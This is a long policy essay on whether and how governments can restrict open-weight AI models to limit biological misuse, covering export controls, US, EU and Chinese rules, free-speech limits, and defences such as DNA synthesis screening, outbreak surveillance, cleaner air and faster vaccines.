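After a model is published, governments can best restrict its use through cloud providers. ChinaTechNews reports that Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per weight, it would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, about as much as 47 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who wanted to run it would have to rent computers, and a government could require the rental company to check who they are. But an identity check doesn't reveal what a customer asks the model. The hardware barrier is also temporary, since Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up to frontier models within a year.

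Making a biological weapon is already a crime in most countries, so criminal law applies directly to anyone who uses a model to make one. The law works mainly by deterring people, because the police can detect little until a person orders materials or involves someone else.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models whose weights are widely available. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published it in July 2024. The agency assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, compare them with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to limit future releases.

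The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured openness more strongly. It argued that open models help start-ups, researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a closed provider, and that American open models could become global standards. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. It also called for testing frontier models for biological and other security risks, but did not require models to pass these tests before open release.

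The government then restricted the export of working AI models for the first time, and the models were closed. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

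Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lawfare also mentions a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Neither account gives biology as the reason. The Commerce Department later let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

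A single letter made two models unavailable to everyone for up to 18 days. No developer could have obeyed a similar order for weights it had already published. Within days of the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any company download and run it, and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reports. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the directive, and the model was months behind Fable 5, but the directive still gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that the US government cannot switch off.

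### Published material in export law

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company that a particular export requires a licence. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the law does not settle whether a provider has "exported" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to a hosted model and receives a reply. It is much easier to argue that an export has occurred when a company sends the weights themselves to a foreign customer.

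Publishing a model's weights usually takes them outside export law. US export regulations treat technology as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and they do not control most published technology. Export controls are meant to keep technology out of certain countries, which is pointless if anyone can download it.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the rule, quotes its exemption for the weights of any "published" model. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that open-weight models fell outside the controls. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer, but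 not to publish the same weights for everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

This gives developers of biological models an incentive to release them openly rather than restrict access. Under the managed-access scheme that Carter and Butchello propose, scientists who download a risky model must promise not to pass it on. That promise restricts further distribution, so the model probably would not count as published. If officials controlled such models, a university that checked each foreign user could need licences, while one that posted the weights openly would not. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue more generally that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

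Export law is also difficult to apply to model outputs. According to an article in Just Security, the rules were designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, but a model can generate controlled technical information on demand for anonymous users. Officials can at least question the company that runs a hosted model, but when someone runs a downloaded copy at home, there may be no transfer between two people.

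*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The most promising chokepoints are probably those that remain scarce or private: advanced chips, unpublished weights, and the hosted models from which competitors might distil abilities. This approach has limits, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models despite chip controls. Another article in Just Security similarly concludes that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers around the world share and adapt open weights.

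### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed regulating frontier models more directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe no exemption for open-weight models in any of the bills.

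Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July text, which Trahan has since revised, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). On a plain reading, that would include posting weights for download. The developer would then have to publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risks before or at release (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The largest developers would also need outside verification, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

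Some of the July text fits hosted models better than open-weight ones. Developers would have to report unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum commentary, puts the deadline at 72 hours. For a closed model, such a report warns officials of a theft. An open-weight model's licence usually lets anyone take and alter the weights, so most changes would be authorised, and the developer would rarely hear of them anyway.

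Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Approval before release suits open-weight models because the regulator can still prevent publication at that stage. But it could not undo a mistaken approval once the weights were published, whereas it could later withdraw its approval of a hosted model.

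The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with support from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and followed it with a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and would require models to meet government safety standards.

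The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could discourage publication, since a developer might have to pay for harm caused by a copy it could not stop. Liability would less clearly address biological misuse, in which a person would deliberately use the model's advice to cause harm. Courts would also have to decide whether a developer is responsible for a copy that someone else has retrained.

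Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after the law passes, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If open models stay four months behind closed ones, abilities that closed models have when the law passes could be available in open models about 14 months before those measures apply.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would prohibit the release of a covered model, explicitly including open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Under such a law, evaluators could test an altered version of a model before the public got the original, as OpenAI did privately with gpt-oss.

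### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open models from some duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The developer then need not prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

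The exemption does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble lists help with biological weapons among the risks to consider. These duties also apply to foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that offer models in the EU.

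Open-weight developers can do the testing as well as anyone, but they have more difficulty with duties that continue after release, such as tracking incidents, because they cannot see private use. The Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the weights have been published, such an order could remove the official download page but not the copies people have already made. Enforcement therefore has to happen before copies spread, but the Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026.

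Specialised biological models mostly fall outside these rules. A program that only predicts DNA sequences is hardly a general-purpose model, and the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Most of these biological models would also fall below computing thresholds. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about nine trillion DNA letters, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifth of the EU's threshold.

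### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The proposal followed months of private talks between officials and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), the options discussed ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

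AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would exempt technology already available through open-source releases or academic papers, which would include model weights that are already public. The draft does appear to cover future releases. Most AI technology would remain freely exportable and open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. Some transfers have required registration since 16 October, ahead of the final rules.

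An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". This suggests that companies now need the government's permission to publish a new model, even if permission is easy to get. The same account said the rules would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

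The Chinese draft would restrict nearly the opposite of what the American directive of June does. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even when those services run a controlled model. Beijing wants oversight when a company transfers the technology itself or installs it on servers abroad. This distinction is more useful for preventing misuse, because it targets the copies that nobody can supervise.

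Published accounts of the draft do not indicate that it covers AI that gives dangerous biological help. The reported biomedical items include some new cell and gene therapies and a class of drugs that silence genes. The draft would prohibit the transfer of their intellectual property, which protects an industry more than it prevents weapons. The misuse provisions for AI concern hacking. ChinaTechNews reports a proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious software and restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. The data rules could still cover a biological model if officials classed its training data as important, but that decision would depend on where the data came from rather than what the model could do.

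Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. The registration system may prove more important than the present list, because officials could later use it to ask about biology.

### Free speech, foreign publishers and ageing thresholds

In the United States, a law that requires permission to publish weights would face a free speech challenge. The closest precedents concern 1990s rules that required a licence to export encryption software, even just to post the code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges found the rules an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

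Courts have also allowed limits on what code does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was a form of speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the program also performed a function. Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas and nobody can read a trillion numbers set by an algorithm. But researchers do publish weights to share scientific work, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that stop publication in advance. A law that required safety tests for the most capable models would probably be easier to defend than a general ban on publishing.

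Stopping one publisher from releasing dangerous information may not keep it secret if others can publish it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

Foreign publishers pose the same problem for models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls may push development abroad and leave officials knowing less about where models go. By Raschka's measure, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December was Chinese, so a US ban on all American open weights would not have changed the best model that anyone could download.

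As training methods improve, models below a fixed threshold of training computation become more capable. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered GPT-5 or Kimi K2.5, and the EU's presumption would not have covered Kimi K2.5. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. If it improves threefold a year, the same reduction will take about 25 months.

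Lawmakers could regularly lower the computing threshold, but it would then cover more and more ordinary developers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make changes slow, because Congress would have to approve any new definition the energy secretary proposed. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A threshold based on tests of biological ability would track the danger more closely than one based on computing, but regulators would need better tests than those now available and would have to apply them to altered copies of each model.

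### What binding a few developers could achieve

Supporters of regulation can answer that a law only needs to cover the few companies near the frontier, because the public would then have to wait for a smaller developer to catch up. Suppose the leading companies can each use 10^26 operations for training and the next group can use 10^25. Based on the efficiency figures above, the next group would need 15 to 25 months to catch up, compared with the present lag of about four months. Governments could prepare defences during the extra year.

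That estimate is probably too optimistic, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 much sooner than efficiency gains alone would explain, possibly with the help of distillation. A law would therefore provide more time if closed developers also made their models harder to distil, and less if one of the smaller developers obtained stolen weights.

The delay also depends on China taking part. If Chinese developers had withheld their strongest models while American developers carried on as before, Amazon's model would have been among the best available on 3 December, and the public would have been up to 84 days further behind (177 − 93, on Raschka's figures). If both countries had restricted their developers, the best open model would have come from elsewhere, perhaps Mistral in France. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading publishers, but Europe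 would need to join fairly soon.

The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. Both also belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. Neither country would gain from an epidemic that someone started with the help of a downloaded model. A narrow agreement on open models could require developers in both countries to test for a short list of dangerous biological abilities before publishing weights, and to withhold any model that had those abilities or reduce them before release.

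A safety rule would still be harder for China to accept than for the United States, because Chinese companies depend far more on open weights. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the rule would protect American market share. It might more readily accept a limit on particular biological abilities, similar to the cuts Moonshot made for hacking, than a general limit on publishing models.

If two governments agreed to limits on publishing models, compliance would be easier to check than in most arms control, because each side could download and test the other's published models. Tests would reveal a violation within days, but by then the weights would be public, so the agreement would also have to require tests before release. Each government would need some reason to trust the other's results. Universities that publish biological models would need separate rules because there are so many of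 them.

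## Protection that does not depend on controlling models

Even an agreement between the leading AI powers would probably only delay the publication of dangerous models. Some biosecurity specialists therefore place more emphasis on defences that work whatever an attacker has learned. To cause an epidemic, a person has to obtain materials, make a living agent and infect people, and the infection then has to spread. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends measures at several points in this process. Pathogens can cause harm without any help from AI, so these measures would be useful even if models added little to the risk.

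### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown and a former member of OpenAI's board, made the case for this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguished between following the most advanced AI and keeping a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, away from the public. Governments can do the first by watching the few companies with enough computing power to build the most advanced systems. The second is harder because a given ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year.

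Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that real nuclear controls took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They were enforceable to some extent because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that has no equivalent for model weights.

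Toner calls the time lag between the best closed models and what the public can download an "adaptation buffer". During this lag, governments can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. So Toner supports some restrictions on models, but as a way to gain time for other defences.

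The buffer could be too short. Toner acknowledges that AI may advance too quickly for society to adapt, and that a new technique could suddenly make existing public models more capable. Toner also thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that the danger was less advanced than that, but a government loses much less by starting to prepare too early than by starting too late.

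Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues reached a similar position a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that limiting the spread of AI blocks good uses along with bad ones and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They divided adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. In biology, refusing to sell someone dangerous DNA would avoid the harmful use, clean indoor air would defend against it, and treatments would remedy the damage.

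### How DNA makers check their orders

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the most valuable point of control because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. A small number of companies in a few countries make most of the complex synthetic genes.

Their customers are mainly university laboratories, drug companies and makers of diagnostic tests. A scientist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a supplier as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and posts it. With synthesis screening, the supplier makes some checks first:

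1. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.
3. If the software flags the sequence, a specialist looks at it and may ask the customer to explain the project. Many flagged orders come from researchers with good reasons, who then receive their DNA.
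4. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the supplier refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

Under American guidance, customers who pass on a sequence of concern should also check the next recipient and record the transfer, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office.

The supplier sees the same order whether the customer consulted Claude, an altered open-weight model or a textbook. A person who has removed a model's refusals still has to satisfy the supplier, even if the model's developer does nothing. Publishing a model's weights therefore leaves this safeguard in place, which is why it matters so much in the forecasts of Williams and colleagues.

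AI makes screening by software harder. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, and that efforts to expand the lists could fall behind. Teran reports that current proposals recommend exploring ways to screen sequences by what they do. AI models that predict a sequence's function could help. Customer checks are less affected because they depend on who is ordering.

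### American rules in late 2026

The United States relied mainly on voluntary screening until 2024, when the government told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened. Suppliers only had to declare that they did so. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the policy works. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must use approved suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test how well the screening works.

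The companies that run the screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

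The policy does not bind laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but those that serve only customers without federal funding have little reason to pay for screening. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would close most of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in January.

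| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federally funded life-science researchers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to buyers in the United States |
| Enforcement | NIST tests screening services and suppliers | Audits, including simulated attacks at random intervals |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without federal money | Up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
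| Timing | In stages, with full force in October 2027 | Rules due within a year of the law passing |
| How it could end | A later administration could revise it | Congress would have to change the law |

S. 3741 would also let suppliers review orders from established universities faster and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. These provisions matter because scientists will resent a safeguard that holds up ordinary work for weeks.

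The bill has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other companies operate and pay for. Mandatory screening is also in the DNA manufacturers' interest, because many leading firms already meet the bill's standards, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS Commends Senators' New Bill to Create Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), and now compete with suppliers that save money by not screening.

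Neither S. 3741 nor a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. NTI wants sponsors to combine them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress. It also wants the law to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 does not.

Funding is another weak point. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money, according to Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

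Rules abroad are less advanced. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. In most other countries, suppliers decide for themselves whether to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. Companies that sell only in their own region would not have that incentive.

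### Finding an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the speed of detection largely determines how bad an outbreak gets. If infections double every four days, health officials who discover the outbreak 12 days (three doublings) sooner will face one-eighth as many cases.

The United States' BioWatch programme has sampled the air in major cities since 2003 to detect biological attacks, at a total cost of more than $1 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how naturally occurring microbes repeatedly set off false alarms, which made officials trust the system less and complicated their response. A system that looks for a short list of known agents would also miss a new one.

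Wastewater monitoring avoids some of these problems. Infected people shed genetic material whether or not they see a doctor, so one sample from a sewage plant can cover a whole district. Laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. This produces an enormous amount of data, nearly all from harmless organisms, and AI is well suited to sorting it. The US Defense Department has started a project to use AI for this kind of surveillance. Open models could be particularly useful to health agencies in poorer countries, which could run them on their own computers without paying an American company or sending it sensitive data.

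### Cleaner air and protective equipment

Cleaner indoor air works against any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. In a well-mixed room with an infected person in it, the concentration of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the room's air. Raising that rate from two air changes an hour to five, the minimum that American health officials have recommended since 2023, cuts the concentration by about 60% (1 − 2/5). Ventilation and filters can achieve this, and ultraviolet lamps can have a similar effect by disabling viruses in the air.

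A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and their owners pay for improvements that mostly benefit other people. AI can do little to speed up these improvements.

Protective equipment is easier to buy in advance. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that health officials thought a year of a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would stretch a stockpile further, because each one can protect a worker for months. With good respirators, workers can keep hospitals, electricity and food supplies running while scientists develop a vaccine. The equipment is useful only if it reaches workers within days. Toner, who claims no expertise in biosecurity, mentions stockpiling it for rapid distribution as one example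 of how governments could use the buffer, not as a firm recommendation.

### Faster vaccines and treatments

The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials received authorisation 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days for future pandemics. Designing a vaccine is now quick, and trials and manufacturing take most of the time. Governments can shorten both by testing vaccine technologies in advance against related viruses and by paying to keep factories ready. American policy has partly moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies can redesign fastest.

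AI helps more with treatments and vaccines than with any other defence, and many of the tools are open. Teran reports that researchers used RFdiffusion, a protein-design model, to make proteins that bind to their targets about as strongly as antibody drugs. Its successor, RFdiffusion3, is open-source and about ten times faster. In another project, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, though such laboratories still can't switch between tasks as flexibly as a person.

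Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that these benefits deserve at least as much attention as the threat. But a better design does not shorten a safety trial much, so AI will probably save less time overall than its laboratory results suggest.

### Time needed and time available

The delay between closed and open models is short compared with the time these defences take:

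| Defence | Time needed | Compared with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| US screening policy, from publication to full force | 340 days | Nearly 3 times as long |
| Rules under S. 3741, after the law passes | Up to 1 year | 3 times |
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from genome to authorisation | 326 days | Nearly 3 times |
| The hardest defences in a RAND plan of August 2026 | More than 4 years | More than 12 times |

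A government that waits for a closed model to show a dangerous ability before it acts will therefore be too late. This makes better forecasting, Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer, at least as important as delaying open releases. There may still be time. The RAND plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

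A law that extended the lag to between 15 and 25 months, the optimistic range for binding only the leading developers, would leave enough time to put the screening rules into effect but not to build RAND's hardest defences. Those defences would last, however. An air filter keeps working no matter what anyone publishes, whereas a restriction on a closed model stops protecting the public once an open model catches up.

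### Whether defenders can keep up

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* sets out the main objection, that biology favours the attacker. An attacker needs to succeed only once, at a time and place of their choosing, while defenders have to protect everyone all the time. Vaccines also have to go through safety trials, which weapons don't. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that AI is also shortening the time attackers need. Toner thinks that relying on defenders always having a better model than attackers will work only to some extent and in some cases.

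Defence is expensive too. A bipartisan American commission estimated in 2021 that its original Apollo plan would cost about $10 billion a year for ten years. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.2% a year, and their definition included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. At that level of damage, the expected loss is only $2 billion a year (0.002 × $1 trillion). If the outbreak were as costly as COVID-19, which two American economists estimated would cost the United States $16 trillion, the expected loss would be $32 billion a year. Deliberate attacks alone might therefore not justify the spending. The case is much stronger if natural pandemics are included, because the same monitoring, air filters and vaccine factories work against them.

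Supporters of layered defence also reply that no single layer has to be perfect. IFP estimates that screening will meaningfully reduce risk once about 80% of commercial suppliers do it, as long as attackers can't tell which ones do. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set that level as a goal for 2030, and wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would catch it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A second, independent obstacle that stopped half of the remaining attempts would leave 14% of all attempts (0.28 × 0.5).

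Real obstacles are not independent. A person skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next, so the true figure would be higher than 14%. But even a moderate chance of being caught may deter someone who needs to avoid police attention, and each failed attempt takes up the attacker's time and leaves evidence for investigators.

### Lone attackers and states

The RAND plan covers only attacks at least ten times as severe as COVID-19 and concentrates on preventing them. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the plan's nine defences and the six types of attacker it considers, from an individual with few resources to a state with science almost as advanced as America's. It finds that the attackers who are easiest to block tend to be the hardest to deter.

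A lone attacker or small group has to buy materials and services from companies, so DNA screening and controls on other supplies matter most. Threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter someone driven by ideology. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes better enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment among its priorities. Improving enforcement should be quicker than writing new rules.

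RAND also proposes combining warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since each may see only part of a pattern. Open models weaken this defence because their developers have no records of private use to share, which makes the DNA suppliers' records more important to investigators.

A state can make its own DNA, employ experienced scientists and train its own models, so neither screening nor limits on open weights would do much to stop it. Other countries can still deter it by threatening to retaliate against its territory, economy or government, provided investigators can trace an outbreak to those responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), adds another form of deterrence. If a country can detect an outbreak quickly, protect its workers and produce treatments, an enemy has less to gain from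 starting one.
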